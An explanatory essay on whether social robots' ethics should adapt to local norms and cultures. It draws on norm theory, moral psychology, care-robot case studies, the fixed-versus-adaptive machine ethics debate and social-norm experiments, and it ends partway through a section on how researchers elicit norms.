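# Can robots' ethics adapt to social situations and cultures, and what can social psychology contribute?

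## What is a norm, and what would it mean for a robot's ethics to adapt?

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines whose own decisions take moral considerations into account. Computer ethics, by contrast, concerns how people use computers. The writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987, and researchers held the first symposium on it in 2005. Some researchers start from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty, and try to turn it into rules that a machine can apply. Others start by asking what the people the machine will work among expect of it.

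Social robots have a body and interact with people through social behaviour such as speech, gaze and gesture, so it is natural to start from people's expectations of them. People in a hospital have expectations that no moral theory spells out, such as when a robot should knock or who may hear a diagnosis. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that robots acting as collaborators or social partners need a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply the norms of the people around them. They argued that this capacity is flexible and sensitive to context in humans, who update their norms continuously. A robot with the same capacity would behave differently in different places. Whether its ethics would also differ, or only its manners, depends on what a norm is and which part of it changes.

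### The parts of a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, offer a working definition that combines several earlier ones. A norm, on their account, is an instruction to do something, or to refrain from it, which holds for a given community in a given context. Two conditions make the instruction a norm. Enough members of the community must demand of each other that they follow it, and enough of them must actually do so. The formal version is a tuple, an ordered list of elements:

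N = ⟨S, C, A, D<sub>f</sub>, P⟩

- S is the social community. It may be as large as a country or as small as the staff and residents of one institution.
- C is the context. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, include in it the place, the time, the type of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role.
- A is the action. The 2019 paper uses the word broadly, so that it also covers omissions and bringing about an outcome.
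- D<sub>f</sub> is the type of norm together with its force. D, the "deontic operator" (deontic means "to do with duty"), marks the norm as a prescription, which tells people what to do, or a prohibition, which tells them what not to do. The subscript f is how strongly people demand compliance.
- P is prevalence, the share of the community that in fact follows the norm.

A single scale can represent both a norm's type and its force, from −1 (the strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (the strongest prescription). English has words for points along this scale, such as "forbidden", "frowned upon", "suggested" and "required". A robot that is unsure of the local norm can store a range of values for the force instead of a single number.

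Much of what looks like a change in norms is a more detailed description of the context element. Malle and colleagues imagine a nurse-assistant robot with the norm "be quiet in a patient's room". Later it learns to answer when the patient asks a question, and to announce itself when it brings medication. The three instructions don't contradict one another, because each belongs to a different variant of the same context.

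The definition does not specify how many people are "enough". A community split into two camps on a question may have no norm on it. The definition also does not require a norm to be good. Norms that discriminate against women and minorities meet both conditions wherever people follow them and hold each other to them.

### Preferences, values, laws, and what people actually do

A norm is something people do and also insist that others do. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. Standing in line follows a norm, while eating ice cream is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. An observer who only counted how many people did each could not tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes a similar point with morning tooth-brushing,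 which nearly everyone does, but nobody does because others do.

Demand therefore separates norms from habits and tastes. Some theorists also make sanctions part of the definition, so that a norm exists only where people punish breaches. Malle, Bello and Scheutz do not, since a community might follow a norm so reliably that nobody ever needs to punish anyone. The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, settle on accountability, meaning that a norm puts people in a position to praise and blame each other for what they do.

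Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but not always. While a community's norms are changing, people may go on demanding a behaviour that fewer and fewer of them practise. Conversely, almost everyone may follow a norm that people demand only weakly, because following it benefits them. In an odder case, described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that they would not have to share the kill. They were avoiding the context in which the sharing norm applied (C in the tuple), which they would have had no reason to do if the norm had lost its force. Someone watching them would have seen no sharing and might have concluded that no such norm existed.

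Values are broader than norms. They are ideals, such as honesty and loyalty, that a person can live up to through many different actions, whereas a norm concerns a particular action in a particular context. Two communities can both value respect but show it in opposite ways, one by looking an elder in the eye and the other by looking down.

Unlike norms, laws are explicit and have an official procedure for changing them, such as repeal by a legislature. The two overlap, and *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives the example of the rule about which side of the road to drive on. But a norm can guide behaviour without being written down.

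### Moral norms and conventions

People treat some norms as binding in a way that others are not. In the 1970s the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether young children notice the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the experimenter tells a child about a transgression, such as one pupil pushing another off a swing or a pupil coming to school in pyjamas, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. Turiel classes the judgment as moral if the child answers yes to both, and as conventional if the child says the act would be acceptable without the rule.

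By age four, most children answered differently for the two kinds of case. In an interview reproduced in *Social Domain Theory*, a four-year-old who had just seen a boy hit another too hard said hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, "because he could get hurt and start to cry".

Turiel also claimed that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights. This claim has met more resistance. The psychologists Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people outside the West moralise a much wider range of acts. Many of the early cross-cultural studies on both sides had methodological problems. Two later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions close to Turiel's and also asked whether anyone had been harmed. Their cases included eating a pet dog that a car had run over and cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants often judged such acts harmless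 but still gave the "moral" pattern of answers.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols found something similar when he asked participants about a dinner guest who spits into his own water before drinking it. Participants thought this was wrong even if the hosts allowed it. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants said that the other guests were negatively affected, so perceived harm may explain the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is still unclear whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures.

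For robots, it is safer to keep Turiel's questions without deciding in advance what moral norms are about. A moral norm is then one that people treat as binding whatever the local rules are, and a convention is one that they treat as depending on local agreement. Sorting norms into these two kinds requires studying each community. Some communities may not make the distinction at all. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* allows that a distinctively moral psychology could be largely a Western product. Turiel's questions also can't establish whether people are right to treat a norm as moral.

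### A missed dose

The following case illustrates these distinctions. A robot in a care home reminds residents to take their medicine and records whether they do. One resident has skipped her evening dose. Her daughter visits, finds the robot in the corridor and asks whether her mother has been taking her tablets.

The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* cites a representative survey in which three quarters of respondents approved of using a technically mature robot to remind people to take their medication, eat or drink. People disagree more about what the robot should do with what it has recorded. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, report on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. Some groups consisted of people aged 62 to 95, others of professional carers, and others of relatives and friends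 who gave unpaid care. They discussed care robots in private homes, a slightly different setting, but the same questions apply. In one scenario Marie, who is 78, accepts the robot's reminders about her antibiotics, ignores its reminders to raise her leg, and misleads her nurse about how much she moves.

Some of the older participants thought the robot should tell the nurse, since "otherwise there is no point having the robot doing these things". Others called this sort of monitoring unethical. Whether the robot should tell relatives is a harder question. Jenkins and Draper point out that confidentiality is a reason not to pass health information to anyone outside the care team. Yet a relative who provides care would have noticed a missed dose herself if the robot had not taken over the job, and she may resent not being told.

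It was also not obvious which relative was the right one. In another scenario, two daughters-in-law helped care for an old man, and several participants thought decisions about him belonged to his sons because the sons were his blood relations. This view was about who may decide, not who may be told, but a robot that treated all family members alike would have missed the difference between the sons and the daughters-in-law.

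### What can change: facts, weights or principles

Suppose that the robot in one home tells the daughter and an identical robot in another home does not. Their ethics may still be the same. Both may follow the principle that health information goes only to people whom the resident has approved, and only one of the mothers may have approved her daughter. The medicine matters too, since missing a heart drug is usually more dangerous than missing a vitamin tablet. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems described Annie, an elderly woman who refuses her medication at home, and asked readers which responses by her robot would be permissible, depending on the consequences for her health. In these cases the robot adapts to facts, applying the same principle but acting differently because the circumstances differ.

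People's moral judgments also depend on their factual beliefs. Many of the American students whom Turiel and two colleagues questioned for a 1991 monograph thought abortion wrong because of the harm to the unborn child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them with Hindus who hold certain beliefs about the consequences of eating chicken the day after one's father has died. People with those beliefs think the meal does harm and others don't, but both may accept the same principle against harming people.

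A family might believe that talking about illness makes an old person sicker. A robot could respond to this belief in two ways without changing its principle. It could disregard the belief as a medical error, or it could take the belief into account because such talk would distress the family, whether or not the belief is true.

A deeper kind of adaptation changes the weights of norms. Both homes may recognise the same norms but rank them differently. Malle and colleagues propose that a robot facing a conflict of norms should pursue its goal in the way that violates norms least, with violations of stronger norms counting for more. In the simplest version, an action's violation score is the sum of the absolute values of the forces of the norms it breaks. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

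| | First home | Second home |
|---|---|---|
| Do not disclose health information | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Answer relatives' questions | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Do not lie | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Cost of telling the daughter | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of openly declining to answer | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cost of saying that the dose was taken | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot declines to tell her in the first home and tells her in the second. It doesn't lie in either home. Its conduct has reversed even though no norm has been added or removed.

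A change of principles means that the list itself is different. In a third home, residents and families may hold that information about an old woman's health belongs to the family, that her children are responsible for her treatment, and that a robot would be wrong to keep a missed dose from them. Nobody in this home expects confidentiality between mother and daughter, so there is no such norm for another to outweigh.

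The border between weights and principles is blurred. A prohibition whose force shrinks towards zero ends as a permission, with no obvious point at which the norm disappears. The difference still matters in practice, because a robot that has the norm at low force will register a conflict and may ask for help, whereas a robot without the norm will simply answer the question.

Malle and colleagues describe three corrections that a human teacher might give a robot, which roughly match the same division. The teacher can tell the robot that it has mistaken the context, that it has given a norm the wrong force, or that a norm is missing. The last correction matches only loosely, because their example of a missing norm, that the robot must get the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication, is a local rule rather than a new moral principle.

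### Adapting to a person, a setting or a culture

Whatever changes, the robot may be adapting to a single person. The resident might have told the robot months ago that her daughter worries too much and should hear nothing about tablets. Jenkins and Draper suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to information about them, and revisiting the decision at intervals. One resident's wish is not a norm, because it doesn't have a community's backing. The robot considers it as a fact when deciding what to do, because there is a norm that residents' wishes count.

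Adaptation to a person can go further. *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses the proposal that a care system should be a "moral avatar" of its user, making decisions according to the user's own moral outlook. Two robots in neighbouring rooms might then weigh safety against independence differently. Vanderelst and Willems likewise expected that users might have to tune their robots substantially before deployment if opinions about Annie varied widely.

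Adapting to a social setting means responding to a change in C while S stays the same. The daughter may ask in private or in front of other residents, with or without a nurse present. The robot's role is also part of the setting. Jenkins and Draper argue that a robot working as an extension of the care team may legitimately report a missed dose, while a companion robot that did so could lose the resident's trust, and with it the benefit of the companionship.

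When a robot adapts to a different culture, S changes from one community to another that has its own history of demands. Even if the context is identical, the norms may differ in force or content.

The dispute is about whether a robot should act on different moral principles because the community around it holds different ones. The dispute includes cases where the principles are the same but their weights differ enough to reverse what the robot does, as they did between the first two homes. Adapting to situations is not in dispute, because a fixed moral code can include conditions. A robot with such a code could still check a consent list, lower its voice in company and keep a resident's secret. Changing a convention, such as whether the robot calls the daughter by her first name, matters little morally. The question is about conduct, so a person can favour local adaptation without accepting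 relativism, the view that moral truth varies from one community to another.

The two sides can also be hard to tell apart. Someone who wants one ethics everywhere may state it very abstractly, for example as "treat people with the respect they are due", and let local norms settle what respect requires. A robot that keeps quiet in one home and speaks up in another is then applying the same principle to different facts, so its ethics haven't changed. The two sides still disagree when a community's norm conflicts with the principle. If the norm is that staff should mislead residents about what is in their tablets, the robot must either follow it or refuse.

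## Why not give every robot the same fixed ethics?

Designers could avoid the problem of local norms by choosing a moral theory or a set of rules, writing it into a robot's software, and shipping the same version to every country. The rules could still contain conditions, but the robot could not add, drop or rerank rules to suit the views of the people around it.

### Coding an ethics in advance

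The best-known fixed code is the three laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. Many of his plots depend on conflicts between the laws. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers that describe an ethical machine in enough detail to build it, and sorts the machines by type of ethical theory. One of the papers, from 2004, describes two programs, the consequentialist Jeremy and the deontological W.D., so the survey has 50 entries.

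| Type of theory | How the machine decides | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | It checks an action against rules or duties | 15 |
| Consequentialist | It looks for the action whose outcome is best for overall well-being | 9 |
| Particularist | It judges case by case, with precedents and rules of thumb | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | It acts as a person of good character would | 0 |
| Hybrid | It combines two or more types | 12 |
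| Configurable | Whoever installs the system picks the theory | 4 |
| Ambiguous | The survey could not assign a theory | 8 |

Most of these systems are "top-down", meaning people translate existing moral knowledge into rules or calculations for the machine. A "bottom-up" system learns from labelled examples instead, and a little under a quarter of the systems mix the two methods. The newest systems date from 2018, so the counts describe the field before today's large language models spread.

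The ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed military robots, is an early example whose first version dates from 2007. According to Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*, the robot holds the rules of war as constraints, and some of its modules check each proposed action against them. Another module, the "ethical adaptor", can revise the constraints based on the results of the robot's actions, but only to make them more restrictive. The robot therefore can't learn that something its designers prohibited is acceptable.

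A fixed code is attractive mainly because it is predictable. A top-down system follows guidelines that people wrote beforehand, so its makers can work out what it will do. They can sometimes prove that it meets a specification by using a model checker, a program that tests this exhaustively. A system that learns from examples may pick up the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike those examples. A manufacturer responsible for thousands of robots therefore has good reason to prefer a top-down system.

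But such a proof assumes that somebody already has the right specification, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out. A model checker could prove that a care robot never reveals a missed dose without the resident's consent, but not that consent is the right condition in a home where the family regards such information as theirs.

Coding a single ethical theory into every robot also leaves design choices open. If a robot must follow rules strictly, designers have to write every exception into each rule, which makes the rules very long, and decide in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict. A consequentialist robot avoids these problems but needs a measure of well-being, and two robots with different measures could choose different actions even though they share the same theory.

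The choice of ethical theory is also separate from the choice between fixed and adaptable ethics. The survey classes a proposal by Malle and colleagues as both deontological, because the robot would judge actions by rules, and bottom-up, because it would learn those rules. People who favour local adaptation can accept duties and prohibitions, but they object to the manufacturer supplying all of them in advance.

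### Reasons to adapt to the setting

One argument for adaptation is that the same movement can be right in one setting and wrong in another, depending on how it affects the people present and how they understand it. A robot whose rules mention only the movement will therefore sometimes do wrong. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle gives the example of punching someone, which is acceptable only in certain roles and situations.

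Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, imagine a subtler case. A family's robot can pat shoulders for reassurance and give high fives for fun. It is playing a clapping game with a child. As the game speeds up, the child makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration, and the parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot recognises the child's distress, shows a game on its chest screen and beckons the child to sit in its warm lap. This comes between parent and child, though at another time it might be kind. Arnold and Scheutz ask when such an act would violate norms of intimacy, family bonds, consent or dignity.

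This is a good argument against rules about movements, but not against rules that mention a movement's effects. Designers could give every robot the instruction "do not draw a child away from a parent who is dealing with the child's behaviour". The hard part would be recognising when the instruction applies. So the argument is a reason to improve robots' perception and write more detailed conditions, but the principle can stay the same everywhere.

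Another argument against fixed ethics is the number of norms involved. Malle speculates that people know more norms than they know words in their native language. He invites readers to pick ten random dictionary words, count the norms each brings to mind, and consider how each norm varies with the situation and the people involved. He adds that human behaviour is too varied for programmers to script the right responses to it. If programmers can't specify every norm in advance, the robot has to learn the rest after deployment.

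Malle's own article contains the best reply to this. He writes that robots in the near future will have specific roles in limited settings, which greatly reduces the number of norms each must learn. A care robot, for example, doesn't need to learn how to behave in a kindergarten. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that in many domains moral dilemmas are unlikely to arise, and lay people and experts widely agree about what is right. The list of norms for one care home might be long but still manageable.

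Even if nobody can complete the list, the missing items may be applications of principles the robot already has, such as what counts as respectful on one corridor. The argument shows that a robot must keep learning after it arrives, but not that it must learn new principles.

Adaptation also matters in practice, because a social robot can do little without the cooperation of the people around it. If they stop cooperating with a robot that breaks their norms, it fails at its job. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that an ethical machine is useless if its users don't accept it, and that a machine built on a single theory risks being rejected because human morality is more complex than any one theory. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe a robot that remarks coldly that a man deserves a good deal of blame for hitting a child in the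 face. The judgment may be correct, but the remark could upset a listener, because people expect anyone who shares a norm to show concern or outrage when somebody breaks it.

These works present it as a reasonable expectation that people will reject such robots, but experiments are needed to show how readily they do. Even if the expectation is right, people's acceptance of a robot is a weak guide to whether it behaves ethically. The ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish what people accept from what is acceptable. For example, many people accept phones that track their location, but that doesn't show that the tracking is acceptable. The practical argument is strongest for tone, greetings and other conventions. It applies to moral principles only when rejecting the robot would do harm, for instance if residents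 switched off the robot that reminds them to take their heart medicine.

The argument against fixing the principles themselves is that it imposes one group's moral priorities on everyone else. Defaults usually reflect the priorities of the engineers who wrote them and the people they had in mind. A company that ships one set of defaults worldwide makes everyone else live with those priorities without their agreement. The survey gives this argument some support. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that the field concentrates on "one universal and objective moral agent", with barely any options for adding cultural influences or a society's preferences. Almost all the systems assume that users can't influence the output. About half of the papers allow for more than one ethics, but this can mean only a choice between theories, and in the configurable systems, whoever installs the machine makes that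 choice.

Better perception would not resolve this complaint. If a community ranks a family's right to know above a patient's privacy, a robot with the opposite ranking will override the community every time, however well it understands the situation.

However, the argument can't support a robot that takes all its principles from its surroundings. "Do not impose your priorities on others" is itself a moral principle, and someone who relies on it must think it holds everywhere, including in communities that reject it. Adopting the local view may also impose it on residents who disagree. According to the survey, Americans are roughly divided on abortion and euthanasia, so a robot that followed the majority would overrule a very large minority.

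Universalists can also draw on the legal scholar John Mikhail's proposal that all people share a "universal moral grammar", a common set of principles underlying their moral judgments. If he is right, a default built on those principles would not belong to any one group. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that whether machine ethics should move in this direction is still under debate.

### Competence in place of a theory

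If a robot should adapt at least some of its conduct, it needs abilities that a list of rules doesn't provide. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of the founders of machine ethics, hold that social robots must learn the norms of the places where they work. But they don't think learning is enough on its own. According to Formosa and Ryan, they think the most promising designs are hybrids, in which people set principles and the machine learns from cases.

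Malle and Scheutz ask what ordinary people expect of a morally competent partner, and arrive at five elements:

- a system of norms;
- a moral vocabulary, with words for norms and the qualities of agents, for violations and violators, and for responses such as blame and forgiveness;
- moral cognition and affect, the ability to notice violations, judge them and respond with suitable feeling;
- moral decision making and action, the ability to let norms guide one's own choices;
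- moral communication, which includes criticising others and offering justifications, excuses and apologies.

Being able to recognize when others violate norms doesn't guarantee being able to follow those norms. Young children, for example, notice many violations but often have trouble fitting norms into their own plans. A robot might likewise judge other people's behavior soundly but make poor decisions itself.

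Moral judgment takes more than matching an act to a rule. Malle and Scheutz give the example "Sharon took a t-shirt out of the store without paying", which about 75% of people take to be intentional. If people then learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears, because the need is her reason for taking it. If they instead learn that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, the act looks like an accident. A competent robot would have to change its judgment in the same way and disapprove more strongly of the theft than of the oversight.

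This account departs most from a fixed code in its system of norms. Malle and Scheutz describe three levels of norms. Concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, put into practice middling principles, such as being polite to the elderly, which in turn put into practice abstract values, such as respect and fairness. A defender of fixed ethics could accept much of this by fixing the values and letting the rules vary. But Malle and Scheutz also say that each context slightly rearranges the hierarchy, changing which rules serve which principles and which norms matter more at a given level. Respect could then outrank fairness in some contexts but not in others, so a robot with fixed values could still have different moral priorities in different places.

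None of this requires the robot to be conscious or to have free will in any deep sense. Malle and Scheutz distinguish competence from moral agency, the much-disputed status of a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility. They think most people understand free will as the ability to choose and act without much obstruction, and that what matters in practice is that a robot can take blame into account the next time it chooses. They predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once it appears to have a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements.

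An acknowledged limit of the account is that it lists what people expect of one another without trying to settle what "true" moral competence is. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins provide some indirect support for starting with those expectations. They argue that people's moral reasoning has little to do with ethical theories, and that emotion and irrelevant details of the situation strongly affect it. They use this argument to dispute the hope that building moral machines will teach us about human morality, but it is equally a reason to expect that a robot running on a textbook theory would often surprise the people it works with.

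Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed in their 2018 paper *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* that roboticists ask what behaviour people find socially acceptable instead of what would be ideally ethical. Much of the debate about robot ethics had concerned dilemmas on which humans can't agree, and Rolf and his colleagues took this as a sign that researchers were asking the wrong questions.

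An advantage of the proposal is that engineers can observe how people react to a robot's behaviour, whereas nobody can measure how well that behaviour agrees with the true moral theory. Its weakness is that people can accept behaviour that is wrong. If acceptability is the whole standard, a robot that everybody in a community approves of can't be doing wrong there. Acceptability works well for choosing among permissible behaviours, but it can't replace ethics on its own because engineers would still need another standard to determine which behaviours are permissible.

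### Should robots make moral decisions at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that robots will make moral decisions. They object to artificial moral agents, which are robots that reason about moral matters without a human's input at the time, and in a way that goes beyond safety and security. They examine six reasons that machine ethicists have given for building such robots and find none of them convincing.

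They argue that working in a morally serious place is different from having a moral role. Nobody asks a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. Dangerous machines don't need morals to be safe either. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. If designers can't predict what a complex machine will do, they can restrict where it operates. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but that doesn't matter because it can only play Go.

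Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral". The roboticist Noel Sharkey called it a "trojan horse" that brings in human concepts that don't belong in a computer system. They fear that it encourages people to believe a robot cares for them, which helps sales but harms users. They report that the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey also wants designers to drop the misleading label and build "safe" machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

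This view makes the care home case simple. When the daughter asks about her mother's tablets, the robot refers her to the nurse, as it does with all questions. It also gives reminders and keeps a record. The robot doesn't need to know the family or the local customs because the nurse does.

This is the most serious rival to adaptive ethics because it would make most of that adaptation unnecessary. How far it works depends on the job. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from several machine ethicists, and Fabio Fossa's point seems to matter most. He argues that if a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, handing the task to an autonomous machine hands over the moral part as well. Corti has no moral role because a human operator stays on the line, but no one fills that role when a robot is alone with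 a resident at night.

The critics van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do, since fetching the wine may harm the person's health and refusing limits the person's freedom. But the robot will either fetch the wine or not, and if it can't weigh health against freedom, its designers have already done so for every user. A rule against serving more than three glasses is a moral decision, even if it looks like a safety feature, and some communities and many drinkers would disagree with it.

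Formosa and Ryan make a related reply, using the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves well without representing any ethical considerations, as a cash machine does when it pays out the correct amount. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and acts on them. They argue that only explicit agents can adjust to ethical situations their designers did not foresee. They also reject the worry that moral disagreement makes the project impossible, because killing people for fun is wrong under all plausible moral theories, and there is already broad, though not universal, agreement on principles in medicine and war. This second reply supports a fixed code at least as much as it supports adaptation, since it relies on agreement that doesn't vary from place to place.

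Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, concede much of the objection to calling machines "moral". Their ethical machines make ethical decisions and act on them but lack the qualities that would make them responsible, and they want the designers and builders to be blamed for bad behaviour. This clarifies what machine ethicists mean, but it does less to address what a lonely resident may come to believe about a robot that seems to understand her.

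Predictability also matters. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it inconsistent to say both that robots need moral reasoning because they are unpredictable and that moral reasoning will make the public trust them, though they admit that people sometimes trust unpredictable people. A fixed code helps an engineer who wants to know what the robot will do across all its possible inputs, but a resident who has never read the code wants to know what the robot will do next in her room. Malle observes in his Robohub article that shared norms make people far more predictable to one another. A robot that follows the customs of the house could therefore be easier for the resident to anticipate than one that follows a rulebook from elsewhere, even though it is harder for the manufacturer to certify.

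In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise called "limited moral freedom". A robot would make ethical decisions only within situations its designers have set out, and never in ways that interfere with its safety measures or main goals. A surgical robot would get no such freedom, because a change of plan could injure the patient. A care robot would use it to fit care to each person's values, since good care depends on decisions that carer and patient make together.

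The arguments from meaning, unwritten expectations and cooperation mostly support adaptation that would fit within those limits. The robot could learn whom to address formally, when to stay out of a family quarrel and how firmly to repeat a reminder, all under principles fixed by its makers. The argument from imposition would still apply wherever a community disputed one of those principles. Where people disagree about the ethics, the Andersons recommend keeping a human in the loop, so the robot would hand the decision to a person.

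## How can we find out which norms apply in a situation?

A robot that will follow a care home's norms needs to know some of them on its first day, and its designers have to learn them from the people who live and work there. Those people know far more norms than they have in mind at any one moment, so before designing a survey, it helps to know what brings a norm to mind and when it affects what people do.

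### How settings bring norms to mind

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. These roughly match prevalence and demand in Malle and his co-authors' definition. Cialdini and his colleagues thought that either kind affects behaviour mainly when something draws attention to it. They tested this with littering, because most people disapprove of it but many do it.

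In the first experiment, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. There were no bins, so they had to take it with them or drop it. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter. On the way to the car, each visitor met an actor who either dropped a handbill or walked past. The table shows how many visitors littered.

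| | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Actor walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Actor dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

The actor's littering seems to have made people notice the floor and what others had done there. If they had only been copying him, his littering should have increased theirs on both floors. The gap in littering between the two floors was significantly larger when the actor littered, although the change on neither floor was statistically significant on its own.

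In a later experiment, 484 residents of a women's dormitory found a flier in their mailboxes. When the floor was clean, 10.7% of them littered, compared with 26.7% when it was heavily littered. When the floor was clean except for a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind, only 3.6% littered, and this time the drop was significant. However, the effect may not be reliable. FORRT's teaching chapter *Social Norms* summarises a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, who again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering, but also that even one piece of litter could lead people to litter more.

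Cialdini and colleagues accidentally found a way to test injunctive norms. One windy day, the litter in the garage blew against a wall and looked as if someone had swept it up, and almost nobody littered after the actor dropped his handbill. They then repeated the experiment with 127 visitors and either scattered the litter or swept it into piles. The piles suggested that somebody disapproved of littering. After the actor littered, 45% of visitors did the same among scattered litter, but only 18% did among the piles. When he just walked past, the figures were 33% and 29%.

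The visitors might have been reacting to the actor, who looks especially rude if he litters a freshly swept floor. In a later paper also called *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) reported three experiments with 552 adults that drew attention to the norm against littering in several other ways, including physiological arousal. Participants followed the norm only when they were focused on it.

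These results suggest that a robot could learn the wrong norms by watching people. Visitors to the same hospital garage, who presumably held the same views about litter, littered at rates between 6% and 54% depending on what they had just seen. A robot that watched only when littering was common would conclude that the hospital has no norm against it.

A setting can also bring a norm to mind when nobody else is there. In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) showed 50 students a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw a library and expected to visit it after the experiment, another saw the library but didn't expect to visit, and a third saw an empty railway platform and expected to visit it. The students then decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to go to the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in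 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for the other library group and 578 for the railway group. The groups didn't differ reliably on unrelated words.

In a second experiment, 69 students looked at the same pictures and then read ten words into a microphone. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.5 and 84.6 in the other two groups. Mood and arousal did not explain the difference, and it did not depend on how often the students used the library.

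The groups were small, and so was the effect on their voices. Other laboratories have also failed to reproduce several well-known experiments in which a subtle cue was supposed to change behaviour, so the second result calls for caution. The first result suggests that showing people a picture of a place may not be enough in a survey, because they may need a reason to be there before its norms come to mind.

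### Telling a norm from a habit

A survey can show what people do in a place, but researchers still have to separate norms from habits. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed a way to do this in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, people follow a social norm because of two expectations, and prefer to follow it only if both hold. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. People would keep up a habit even without these expectations.

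A researcher can therefore put four questions to the staff of a care home about knocking on residents' doors:

- Do you knock?
- Do you think people ought to knock?
- How many of your colleagues knock?
- How many of your colleagues think that people ought to knock?

The answers don't yet show whether staff knock because others do it or expect it. To find out, the researcher can describe an imaginary home where few of the staff knock, or where nobody minds if they don't, and ask whether the respondent would still knock there. If she would stop, she has been following a social norm. If she would continue, she may be used to knocking, or she may believe that residents have a right to privacy whatever anyone thinks.

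Bicchieri would classify that last case differently from Malle and his co-authors. A rule that everyone follows out of personal conviction isn't a social norm for Bicchieri, but it counts as a norm for Malle and his co-authors if people also demand it of each other. A robot has to knock either way. Bicchieri's questions matter more for predicting change, because a practice that rests on expectations can collapse quickly once people stop believing in them.

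Aarts and Dijksterhuis asked about both expectations in two pilot surveys, one with 66 students about being silent in libraries and one with 62 about being well-mannered in exclusive restaurants. Students rated what people important to them thought they should do, what most others did, and how they themselves behaved. Their own behaviour correlated with both expectations. When the researchers analysed all the measures together, only students' beliefs about what people important to them thought they should do still predicted their behaviour.

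This fits the idea that silence in a library is a norm because people demand it. But the students rated their own behaviour, and nobody tested whether they would act differently if their expectations changed. In the restaurant survey, the two expectations also correlated at 0.73, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

### Listing norms and recognising them

Researchers can use Bicchieri's questions only if they already have a rule in mind. In their 2020 paper on teaching norms to robots, Malle and colleagues used two methods for finding the rules. In both, they asked people about a context, which they represented by a picture of a scene and a role, such as a waitress in a restaurant.

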